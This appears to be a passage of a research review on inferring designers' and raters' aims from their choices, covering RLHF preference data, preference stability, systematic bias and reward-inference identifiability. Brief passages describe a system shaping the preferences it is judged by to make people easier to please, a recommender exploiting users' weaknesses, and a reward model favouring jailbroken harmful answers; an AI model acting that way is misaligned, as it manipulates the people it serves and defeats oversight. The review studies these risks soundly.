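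In the first dataset, HH-RLHF, raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech came near the bottom, though no principle took priority in every conflict. This ranking makes sense because Buyl and colleagues used the part of the dataset where raters were looking for the less harmful answer.

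When all the relevant principles favoured the same answer, human raters still chose the other one 29% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14% in the other dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Some probably are, but the raters may also have cared about something that wasn't among the 21 principles, or GPT-4o may have misjudged which answer followed them. GPT-4o's own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which is unsurprising because GPT-4o had also judged which answer each principle favoured.

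To compare two sets of priorities, Buyl and colleagues count how many pairs of principles they rank in opposite orders. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half of the pairs. These are the differences from the human raters' ranking:

| | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models trained on the ratings | 14–21% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B before training with a reward model | 69% | 51% |
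| Llama-3 8B after training with a reward model | 71% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B before training with a reward model | 39% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B after training with a reward model | 44% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |

The reward models picked up most of the raters' priorities, but training the two smaller language models with them brought those models no closer to the raters' priorities. An observer who inferred priorities from these language models' choices would therefore have learned little about the people who rated the data. However, Buyl and colleagues measured the language models' priorities by asking which of two answers they preferred, and a model's stated preferences may not match what it writes itself.

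The raters' ranking also describes the raters as a group. If half of them always put free speech above avoiding offence and half did the reverse, the two principles would get equal weights, just as they would if every rater were undecided.

### Compressing ratings into a few principles

Buyl and colleagues needed a list of principles to start with. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way to extract the list from the ratings. The name refers to Constitutional AI, in which developers write a set of principles, or constitution, and a language model rates answers according to it. The inverse method starts from the ratings and looks for a short constitution that would have produced them:

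1. A language model looks at individual comparisons and suggests principles that could explain the raters' choices.
2. The method groups similar suggestions together.
3. It keeps one suggestion from each group.
4. It tests how well each remaining principle explains the ratings.
5. It keeps the principles that do best.

The finished constitution is tested by having a language model apply it to the comparisons and measuring the percentage of choices that match the original ones. People can read and edit the constitution, which they can't do with a reward model's parameters.

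The method's first step generates candidate principles from one comparison at a time, but a single choice usually has many explanations. A rater who picked a longer and more accurate answer may have cared about its length or its accuracy. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) tested the method on real ratings and on artificial ratings generated from known principles. It argues that weak principles from the first step survive into later steps and displace better principles.

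Even good principles don't determine how they should be combined. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of applying the same principles. A language model either read the whole list and made an overall judgment, or each principle got one vote. The two methods agreed on only 73% of comparisons, where chance agreement would be 50%. Suppose the principles are that answers should be accurate, short and polite, and one answer is short and polite but wrong. A majority vote would pick it, but a sensible judge probably wouldn't.

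Clifford and colleagues also refined the principles, which raised the agreement to 78%. Voting then reproduced the raters' choices about as well as the language model did, at around 66%, which leaves about a third of the choices unexplained. Some of these may be slips, and some may reflect disagreements between raters, which a single short list can't represent.

Even a constitution that predicted the ratings well might not contain the raters' reasons. Arbitrary weights predicted as well as the judges' own in Dawes's studies, and two different lists of principles could similarly fit the same ratings. If one list favored long answers and the other favored accurate ones, for example, they would predict different ratings on new cases where the long answers were no longer the accurate ones.

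### Whose intent the ratings show

Developers choose the raters, write the instructions and decide how to combine the answers. Their intent shapes the ratings through these decisions, but less so when they leave more to the raters' judgment. Buyl and colleagues quote the AI company Anthropic as saying it largely let the HH-RLHF raters use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. Priorities recovered from that dataset are therefore mostly the raters' own. OpenAI, by contrast, selected raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, which should bring the ratings closer to its own view, at least on the kinds of cases it checked.

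The question that raters answer also has a large effect. PKU-SafeRLHF contains separate ratings for which answer is better overall, which is more helpful and which is safer. Compared with the priorities behind the overall ratings, those behind the helpfulness ratings differed on 26% of pairs of principles, and those behind the safety ratings differed on 32%. Both differences are larger than the 16% between the raters and a reward model trained on their overall ratings. So an observer who doesn't know what the developer asked raters could easily mistake the effect of the question for a difference in values.

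Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that ratings alone don't fully reveal how a label was decided. When principles conflict or don't settle a case, someone has to make a further judgment. That judgment may come from a rater, the instructions, a tie-breaking rule or the method of combining ratings, and the final label looks the same in each case.

The result may even be something nobody intended. In the jailbreak experiment, the people rating harmlessness would presumably have rejected most of the harmful answers, and a developer who collects such ratings presumably wants them rejected too. But the reward model trained on these ratings pooled with the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time.

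A developer can check whether raters share its priorities by rating some of the conflicting cases itself and comparing the results. It would also help to store each rating with the rater's identifier and the exact question they answered. Without those labels, an observer has to guess which disagreements come from mistakes, which from different aims, and which from different questions.

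## Whether people's choices stay stable over time

Averaging many choices recovers a stable aim only if the person has one. An obvious check is to ask people the same question again on another day, but *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers who model people's moral views almost always survey them only once.

Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list, the number of elderly people who depended on them, their weight and how much they could work afterwards. Each participant did up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different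 order to make the pairs harder to recognise. The two studies had 19 and 52 participants who answered enough questions to analyse.

When nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, people went against their own usual answer at most 1% of the time. On controversial pairs, they did so 10–14% of the time (10–18% according to the paper's abstract). Only five of the 52 people in the larger study answered all six repeated pairs the same way every time.

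These percentages can make people look steadier than they are. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give different answers on about 24% of pairs of occasions (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Because the "usual" answer is whichever one came up more often, someone who answered 20 times by flipping a coin would still score about 59% on average.

Misclicks explain little of this. The larger study asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either, because people took longer over their unusual answers. On one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds for their unusual answers and 9.1 for their usual ones.

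People changed their answers mostly when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's answers, used those weights to score the two patients in each pair, and found that people were less stable when the scores were close (correlation 0.43 on the controversial pairs). This is partly circular, because the fitted weights will tend to give similar scores to a pair that someone answers both ways. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this problem by fitting the weights to other pairs and still found less stability on close choices.

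The noisy-choice model predicts that even someone whose aim never changes will sometimes change their answers on close calls, so these changes are weak evidence against a stable aim. But they do mean that people are least likely to repeat the choices an observer can learn most from.

### Whether the rule changes or only the answers

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Two models of the same person picked the same patient in about 80% of all possible pairs of patients.

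This figure is hard to interpret alone because sixty answers can't determine a rule for the 5.76 million possible pairs in the larger study. Two models would disagree on some pairs even if the person had used the same rule every day. To find out how much, Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly. One rule gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer and used the other features in a set order to break ties. Models of these simulated people's sessions agreed about 88% of the time. Limited data can therefore account for roughly 12 points of the disagreement, leaving about 8 points attributable to the real people themselves.

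Random mistakes could also explain the gap that Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people change their decision rule between sessions. Such mistakes make fitted models differ, and the simulated people never made any. Suppose the flight-booking traveller makes 60 evenly balanced choices in each of two sessions, and an hour is always worth $0.70 to her. By the 1/√n rule, each session gives an estimate with a standard error of about 13 cents, so the two estimates will typically differ by about 18 cents. A better comparison would simulate people who keep a fixed rule but make mistakes as often as the real participants did.

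Models of different people agreed on 73–75% of pairs, about six points less than models of the same person. The true difference is probably larger, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so had less error from limited data than the models of the same person.

Keswani and colleagues ran a similar experiment with many more people. Participants chose between pairs of patients described by eight features, in five sessions over up to two weeks. Among the 404 who completed at least three sessions, answers changed 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair.

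Their best evidence of drift is that models agreed less when the sessions they came from were further apart in time. If people only made random errors, models from sessions a week apart should agree about as well as models from consecutive sessions. The trend was weak, with a correlation of only −0.12, but it is very unlikely to be chance.

To see what was changing, Keswani and colleagues measured how many features each person seemed to use. They estimated the share of a person's decisions that each feature accounted for, s₁ to s₈, and calculated the entropy:

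entropy = −(s₁ ln s₁ + … + s₈ ln s₈)

This measure is 0 for someone who uses only one feature and 2.08 for someone who uses all eight equally. They then split people at the median twice, once by how steady their answers were and once by how similar their fitted models were from session to session.

| | Models more similar | Models less similar |
|---|---|---|
| **Steadier answers** | 147 people, whose rules started simple and got simpler | 49 people, whose rules started more complicated and got simpler |
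| **Less steady answers** | 55 people, whose rules stayed complicated | 153 people, whose rules stayed the most complicated while the weights kept shifting |

Keswani and colleagues suggest that people in the top row were simplifying their rule, while many in the bottom right may have been answering more randomly. This is plausible, but the measurements can't fully separate the two. Someone who answered at random would get small accidental weights on many features, and so would look like someone with a complicated rule. Falling entropy could also mean that people were making fewer mistakes. The measure of shifting weights adds up the changes since the first session, so it can only rise, even if all the changes came from errors in fitting the models.

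Even a real simplification has two possible explanations, as Keswani and colleagues point out, and the choices look the same under both. People may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are the better guide. Or they may have got tired and stopped reading most of the features, in which case their earlier answers are.

People whose choices were less stable were also harder to predict. For models trained on one person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the bottom right of the table than for the 147 in the top left. The difference was only 5 points for GPT-2, a language model trained on everyone's answers, but it made more errors on every group than the individual models did. Some of the extra error for less stable people is unavoidable if their answers vary at random.

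Predictions for the 153 people got worse over time, which is more informative. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on a person's first, third or fourth session, its errors increased as that person answered more questions. The trend for the second session just missed statistical significance. Random variation would have kept the errors constant, so at least some of these people probably changed how they decided.

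All of this evidence comes from members of the public making hypothetical decisions over a few days. Designers know their subject better and live with the results, which might make their choices more stable. But they also work on a system for months or years, so their aims have more time to change.

### People who vary their answers on purpose

Attributing a person's two different answers to random error or drift means assuming that the difference was unintentional. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) tested this assumption in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* with 80 students who chose between lotteries for real money.

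Some questions were easy because one lottery was clearly better, while others were hard. In one hard question, the first lottery paid $1.90 with a probability of three quarters and $3.85 otherwise, while the second paid $0.80 or $4.70 with equal probability. In the first part of the experiment, each question came up several times with other questions in between. Nine in ten students changed their answer to at least one question, almost always a hard one.

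Later, Agranov and Ortoleva asked the same question three times in a row and told the students in advance. The students had no reason to forget their last answer, and their tastes were unlikely to have changed in a few seconds. Still, 71% changed their answer to at least one repeated question. Most of them said afterwards that they had done it deliberately, often to hedge or diversify. In the first part of the experiment, 29% paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin decide.

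Students had little financial reason to hedge across the three questions, since the experiment paid out on only one randomly chosen round. When Agranov and Ortoleva repeated one question with stakes ten times higher, half of the students still varied their answers. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on preferences not fluctuating between consecutive questions, though the students' explanations make that assumption easier to accept.

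If a person wants a mixture, an observer who treats the less common answer as a slip will misread their aim and build a system that always picks the same lottery, which the person avoided when they had the chance. The noisy-choice model also gets the reason for an even split wrong. It would attribute the split to the two lotteries being worth the same, but differences in expected value did little to explain which questions the students answered inconsistently.

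A developer who approves a cautious answer to a medical question on Monday and a bolder one on Tuesday might be undecided, or might want the assistant to give both kinds of answer.

### Choices that go round in a circle

Psychologists have also used repeated questions to look for cycles in one person's preferences, like the one in the 23 voters' majority preferences. In a 1969 experiment, Amos Tversky had eight people choose between each pair of five gambles 20 times. The gambles with bigger prizes had lower chances of winning. Tversky assumed that each person preferred whichever gamble in a pair they chose more often, and concluded that people's preferences could form cycles.

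Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), show that a cycle in someone's majority choices need not mean her preferences are inconsistent. In their example, a student records where his adviser likes to meet. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle because she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the meeting place nearest to her.

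An observer can still test whether someone has a consistent ranking at each moment, even if the ranking changes from one moment to the next. Whenever a person ranks A above B and B above C, they must also rank A above C. Both of the first two rankings must hold on at least P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1 of all occasions, so:

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1

For the adviser, the right side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1, or one third. She picks the alumni centre over the coffee shop exactly one third of the time, so she just passes. Someone who chose A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time, would fail, even though their majority choices rank the three options consistently.

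Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's data on eight people, whom he had picked from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles. Only one of the eight failed by more than chance would explain. In a new experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles, one student failed on two of the sets, and the other 17 passed on all three.

So there is little evidence here that people's preferences are circular. But someone whose ranking changed completely before every choice would also pass this test, so passing shows only that a person could have had a coherent aim each time they chose, not that any aim lasted. The consistency indices for budget choices, by contrast, test for one preference behind the whole record.

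The adviser did have a lasting aim, to walk as little as possible, but her student missed it because he hadn't written down the day of the week. Some of the apparent instability in a designer's choices may likewise come from circumstances nobody recorded, such as which product a rating was for or which deadline was approaching.

### Orderly choices around an arbitrary start

A consistent record may also give a false impression of stability. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They first asked each student whether they would buy each product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay for it. The students knew they might have to buy something at these prices.

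Students whose arbitrary digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. But over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lesser one. They seemed to know which product was better without knowing how much either was worth to them.

In another experiment, people named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. The researchers first asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. On average, the first group then asked for 40 cents and the second for 60. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, and the gap between them didn't close as they gained experience with the noise. A similar starting value also changed how long people would listen to a noise to avoid an unpleasant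 drink, so the effect isn't limited to money.

Ariely and colleagues explain this with memory. Suppose the traveller has never thought about the value of an hour, and anything from $0.50 to $1.50 seems reasonable to her. An airline offers to save her two hours for $2, and she accepts on a whim. She remembers paying $1 an hour, so she accepts every cheaper offer after that. When an offer comes at $1.25 an hour, she has to make another arbitrary decision, and this time she declines. After a few more bookings, her choices imply a value within a few cents of $1.10, and none of them conflict. If she had declined the first offer, the same process might have led her to $0.60.

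Her choices would pass any test of revealed preference. They would also look just like those in the earlier binary search for how much she values Rome, except that here the questions helped to create the value. Her consistency therefore doesn't prove that she had an aim before she started choosing. She may just remember her earlier choices and not want to contradict them.

The same could happen to a designer who gives little thought to the penalty for the first kind of error, enters 10, and then sets every other penalty in proportion to it. Their ranking of the errors may be genuine, but the overall size of the penalties, which determines how much the system will sacrifice to avoid errors, would come from that first number.

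It is less clear how strong these effects are. Later attempts to reproduce the effect of arbitrary numbers on prices have had mixed results, and some found no effect. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argue in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that one reported failure was consistent with the original experiments. The argument about consistency in people's choices doesn't depend on the size of the effect, though, because memory alone can produce an orderly record of choices.

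One way to look for a prior aim is to ask about the same trade-off in an unfamiliar form. Ariely and colleagues suspect that people keep only closely related choices consistent. If $1.10 an hour also fits the traveller's choice between a cheap hotel far from the station and an expensive one nearby, that rate probably reflects more than her memory of air fares. Some people may not have even a rough aim. In later experiments, reported in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that people sometimes had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it.

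### What to do when choices drift

The simplest response to drift is to give recent choices more weight. Suppose each choice gives an estimate of w with a standard error of σ, and w itself moves up or down at random by about d between choices. Older choices help to average out random error, but they say less about the current w. With the best possible weighting, the typical error levels off at about:

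√(σ × d)

In the balanced flight example, σ is $1. If w moves by only one cent between choices, the error never falls below about 10 cents, however long the record gets. With a fixed w, 100 choices would give the same precision. The best weighting here halves a choice's weight after about 70 newer choices.

An observer who gives recent choices more weight assumes that the person as they are now is the one who counts. That seems right if the traveller has retired and has more time, but wrong if her latest choices came at the end of a long day. If her aim never changed and she just makes a lot of mistakes, the observer is discarding good data. Keswani and colleagues therefore suggest reweighting for genuine changes of mind and noise-tolerant methods for random variation, but the observer first has to know which is occurring.

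An observer can also model how the aim changes. Keswani and colleagues describe some methods that assume people are still learning what they want and are designed to serve the preferences they will eventually settle on. In *Repeated Choice*, Lu and Saito model a person who knows her tastes will change and takes this into account when deciding which options to keep open. An observer who ignores this planning can misjudge her attitude to risk. By modelling the change, an observer can learn from old choices without treating them as evidence of current preferences. But a system that acts on the preferences it expects someone to have later puts those ahead of their present ones, and a bad forecast could lead it to override what they want today.

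Developers could instead ask people again after they have had time to reflect, perhaps by showing them where their answers conflict. Favoring considered judgment over first reactions is attractive for important decisions, but reflection won't necessarily uncover an earlier aim. In the noise experiment, a computer checked each person's price against two slightly different ones and asked them to reconsider if their answers were inconsistent. The arbitrary starting value still affected the price they asked for. People who see their contradictions may just pick one answer and stick to it.

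Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and, like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, treat preferences as partly formed when a choice comes up. They cite evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. They also note that people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. On this view, every question a developer asks may change the answer to the next one. Kanwal and Tran want developers to pay attention to how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, and to aim for changes that people would endorse on reflection and that don't result from manipulation.

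This approach gives the final say to the preferences a person forms through a fair process, rather than to any they already have. It suits cases where people have no view yet, but someone has to decide what makes the process fair. Letting a system shape the preferences its developers will judge it by is also dangerous, because the system could do well by making people easier to please.

An observer often can't tell from choices alone which of these approaches fits, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well. A designer who raises a penalty from 2 to 5 could fairly easily write down whether the 2 was a mistake, whether they have changed their mind, or whether the system now runs in a different environment. If it was a mistake, an observer should ignore the old number. If they changed their mind, the old number shows only what they used to want. If the environment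 changed, both numbers are still good evidence of the same aim.

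## Systematic errors that more data does not remove

A designer can only write down the mistakes he knows about. Suppose the designer of a flight-booking tool chooses between pairs of flights so the tool can learn how he trades money against time. He values an hour at $1. But his screen shows prices in large type, and without realizing it, he always chooses as if an hour were worth $0.50.

In every pair, the faster flight saves two hours and costs $1 more. With β at 1, he takes it half the time. An observer who uses the noisy-choice model will then draw these conclusions about w, the value of an hour:

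| Number of choices | Estimate of w | Standard error | Odds in favour of $0.50 over $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.50 | 32 cents | 3 to 1 |
| 100 | $0.50 | 10 cents | 165,000 to 1 |
| 1,000 | $0.50 | 3 cents | about 10⁵² to 1 |

After ten choices, the true value of $1 is only 1.6 standard errors from the estimate, so it is still plausible. After a thousand, it is almost 16 standard errors away. The extra choices reduce the variance but not the bias, so the observer becomes certain of an incorrect estimate.

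### What beliefs converge to when the model is wrong

Let P(c) be the real probability that the designer makes choice c, and let P_w(c) be the probability that the observer's model gives it for a particular w. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly that w describes his choices:

K(w) = sum over c of P(c) × ln(P(c) / P_w(c))

The divergence K is zero when the model predicts the choices perfectly. On average, each new choice shifts the log odds between two values of w by the difference between their divergences. Here K is 0 for $0.50 and 0.12 for $1, so the odds in favor of $0.50 grow as exp(0.12n), where n is the number of choices.

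*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves more generally that if none of the candidates is correct, the observer's beliefs concentrate near those with the smallest divergence. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show through examples that this requires more conditions than statisticians usually assume. When the conditions hold, the observer ends up with the best available description of the choices, which matches the designer's aim only if the model of how he chooses is right.

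The designer's error could also take a form that no value of w describes. Suppose he values an hour at $1 but treats any fare above the cheapest as if it were a dollar higher. If all the pairs save two hours, the observer's estimate converges to $0.50 an hour. If they all save four hours, it converges to $0.75, and if they all save ten, to $0.90. The designer is the same in each case, so the observer becomes confident in an estimate that depends on which pairs the designer happened to face.

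An observer who chooses questions as it learns can make systematic errors worse. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) finds that when learners' actions affect what they see, their beliefs concentrate near whatever best fits the mix of actions so far. If the mix keeps changing, the best fit can keep changing too.

The observer can't rely on error bars to detect systematic errors. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), when the model is wrong, the proportion of 95% ranges that contain the true value can be arbitrarily far from 95%, even if the model can still identify the quantity of interest.

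*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) predicts the same problem in reward models trained on people's ratings. Neural networks can often tolerate a lot of random labelling error. But raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias on the same kind of prompt, and training will reproduce it. Suppose tired raters pick the shorter of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A reward model that fits their ratings exactly will score the shorter answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, however many tired raters there are.

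### Whether behaviour can reveal both the aim and the errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never be enough to learn the designer's bias along with his aim.

They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner, the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour, including all the person's mistakes. They also assume the observer has the best possible data, complete knowledge of what the person would do in every situation.

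Their first premise is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. All of these pairs produce exactly the designer's choices:

| Explanation | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | Cheap, fast flights, with an hour worth $1 | Sensibly, except that large type misleads him |
| Perfectly rational | To do exactly what he does (1 point for each action he takes, 0 for any other) | Always takes the action with the most points |
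| Perfectly anti-rational | To avoid doing what he does (−1 point for each action he takes, 0 for any other) | Always takes the action with the fewest points |
| Fixed habit | Nothing | Follows the same rule whatever the rewards are |

The next premise is that these explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment, so observing him in more environments cannot rule out any of the explanations. The ambiguity about the traveller in Rome and Oslo was milder, because the observer knew how she planned and observing a second, more patient traveller could resolve it.

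Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards. It implies that whatever a system does, its regret under some compatible reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

### Whether simplicity picks out the right explanation

The rational, anti-rational and habit explanations look contrived, so a preference for simple explanations might seem to exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

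Take the simplest pair of planner p and reward R that fits the behaviour. A program can run p on R to get the behaviour, then add a short instruction to follow that behaviour regardless of reward. So:

length of (habit, no aim) ≤ length of (p, R) + c

Here c is the length of the added instruction, which is small in any reasonable programming language. The same construction works for the rational and anti-rational explanations, so all three are among the simplest that fit. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple, because writing it takes only two extra minus signs. For example, the designer might want slow, expensive flights and be almost perfectly bad at getting them.

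The last premise, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture, is that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest ones. They argue that a reasonable explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, that people disagree about what counts as a bias, and that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method without finding one.

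I would put less weight on this premise than on the others, but the report's question does not turn on my view of it.

The arguments given show that the reasonable explanation is complicated, but not that a shorter explanation of the same behaviour exists. If people's choices come from aims and mistakes, the shortest program for their behaviour might include both. The habit explanation would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one. Even a small difference could matter, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely.

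But this would give the observer little to rely on, because the opposite explanation would be only two minus signs more complex. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains when the measure counts a program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three contrived pairs, but should still allow others that divide the complexity differently.

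A system that acts on the reward uses only one half of the explanation, so it matters how the explanation is divided. One could object that this argument would apply to physics too, since physicists could explain everything that happens by a law under which exactly this history occurs. But predictions of events don't depend on how an explanation divides into laws and starting conditions.

### Assumptions about what counts as an error

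Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People often agree when they judge each other's aims, so they must share many such assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. They think writing out a full list by hand would be too complex to be practical.

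Fairly weak assumptions exclude the strangest explanations. The observer could assume that the designer's reward depends only on price and travel time, that he wants less of both, and that he usually picks the better flight. These assumptions rule out the anti-rational designer, the designer with no aim, and the designer who only wants to do whatever he does.

However, the observer infers $0.50 an hour from the same assumptions. If the faster flight costs $0.75 for each hour it saves, the designer usually picks the slower one, even though the faster one is better for him. To infer $1, the observer needs a more specific assumption, such as that type size shouldn't affect the designer's choice. So the absurd explanations are much easier to exclude than the ordinary biases.

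Gorman and Armstrong simulated what can happen when a system optimises for behaviour without separating out the errors. Each day, a recommendation system chose one of 1,000 videos. Some features of a video matched the user's preferences, while others, such as cliffhangers, exploited their weaknesses. When a system that knew the user completely picked the video they were most likely to finish, they finished it 77% of the time but were worse off than if they had done something else, with an average reward of −2.4. When a system picked the video they would most enjoy, they finished it only 46% of the time, but the average reward was about +3. Gorman and Armstrong made up the formulas behind these numbers, so the results illustrate the problem but don't measure its size.

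### Evidence beyond behaviour

The observer could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confident manner that he has a better hand. These opposite aims both lead her to call.

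If Alice were a computer program, its code would show whether it estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called when it expected to win or to lose. But the observer would need to know what the variables in the code stood for. Nobody can yet read a human brain this way.

When the designer is a person, the practical alternative is to tell him about the large type and ask whether he would change his choices. His answers are also behaviour, so the observer has to assume that he is honest and that his second thoughts are better than his first. This seems reasonable for an error he would recognise once he saw it, but less safe for deeper questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people have blind spots about their own biases.

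### Learning the errors from tasks with a known aim

Suppose the designer chooses flights for a customer who values an hour at exactly $1, and he chooses as if it were worth $0.50. The observer can see that his choices halve the value of time. If he also chooses as if his own hour were worth $0.50, he probably really values it at $1.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested a general version of this idea, in which a neural network learns how a person plans. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the network only approximated planning, and the approximation reduced accuracy far more than learning the bias improved it.

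*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) does without a planner and trains a network on many tasks with known rewards to infer the reward directly from behaviour. The network learns which behaviour tends to go with which reward, so it doesn't need a model of why people behave as they do.

The experiments used simulated robot arms, with 1,280 training tasks and 100 demonstrations of each. In one test, the demonstrations were only gestures, in which the arm reached towards a goal without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred reward still learned to carry an object most of the way to the goal. It scored 0.82, where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer. A robot trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and methods that imitated the gestures scored 0 or less.

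The method also worked when the arm circled the wrong place. On a simple reaching task, it scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for the true reward. The method's score fell to 0.50 with only 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states in each. On an older set of grid-world tests, it matched or beat the 2019 approach with every type of biased demonstrator.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the method approaches the best possible performance as its training data grows. But if a bias makes two aims look identical, even the best method can only average over them. The proof also requires that people behave the same way in training and in use.

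This approach avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion because the known rewards supply the information that behaviour lacks. Whether it would work for designers depends on where those rewards come from. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) notes that researchers can't directly observe what a real person wants, so they could be wrong about the rewards they train on. Assigning people an aim avoids this problem, but the method then works only if people make the same errors when pursuing their own aims. That seems likely for an effect of type size, but less likely for a reluctance to spend money, which may disappear when the money is someone else's. Schwarzer and colleagues' tests also used demonstrations from programs with fixed faults rather than from people.

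### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No model of a person is perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred aim. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one, with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. In the proof, this person has an exaggerated liking for actions in tiny ranges around the recorded ones. These ranges hardly affect the person's overall behaviour, but they contain all of the observer's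 data. Real biases are unlikely to line up with the data so precisely.

The encouraging result requires each choice to distinguish between nearby reward functions with at least some minimum sharpness, c. The average squared error in the inferred reward is then limited by how far the model is from the person's real behaviour:

average squared error ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence between the person and the model)

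In the flight model, c is the smallest value of β²h² × p(1 − p) over the values of w that the observer considers. The expression β²h² × p(1 − p) is the earlier measure of how informative a choice is. For the designer who adds an imaginary dollar to higher fares, if the observer considers values of w between $0.50 and $1, c is 0.79 and the divergence is 0.12, so the error can be at most 55 cents. The actual error is 50 cents.

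The limit is on the squared error, so halving the divergence lowers the limit on the error itself by only about 30%. If every choice were obvious, c would be close to zero and the guarantee would be too weak to be useful. The condition can also fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where moving up is the best action if a reward is low or high, but not if it is in between.

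Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship on real behaviour. Ten people played a game in which they landed a spacecraft, and the observer had to infer where the landing pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the observer's model was made more like the players' real behaviour, its error in locating the pad fell steadily. This was an easy case, because only one number was unknown and the model could be adjusted until it copied the players' behaviour.

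*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that none of the standard models can tolerate a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how the environment works. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extends this to discount factors that are only slightly wrong. Hong and colleagues, however, derive a limit on the harm from a wrong discount factor.

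The results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data. Without this assumption, the deposit in the Rome and Oslo example could be any size and the impatient traveller would still act the same way. If the deposit is large enough, a small error about her patience leads to a large error about what she wants. The encouraging result is therefore probably a better guide when the reward has a few well-chosen features than when it is a large neural network.

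A wrong β does less harm if the scale of the reward is free to adjust, which it is not in the flight example. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the noisy-choice model then still ranks behaviours correctly.

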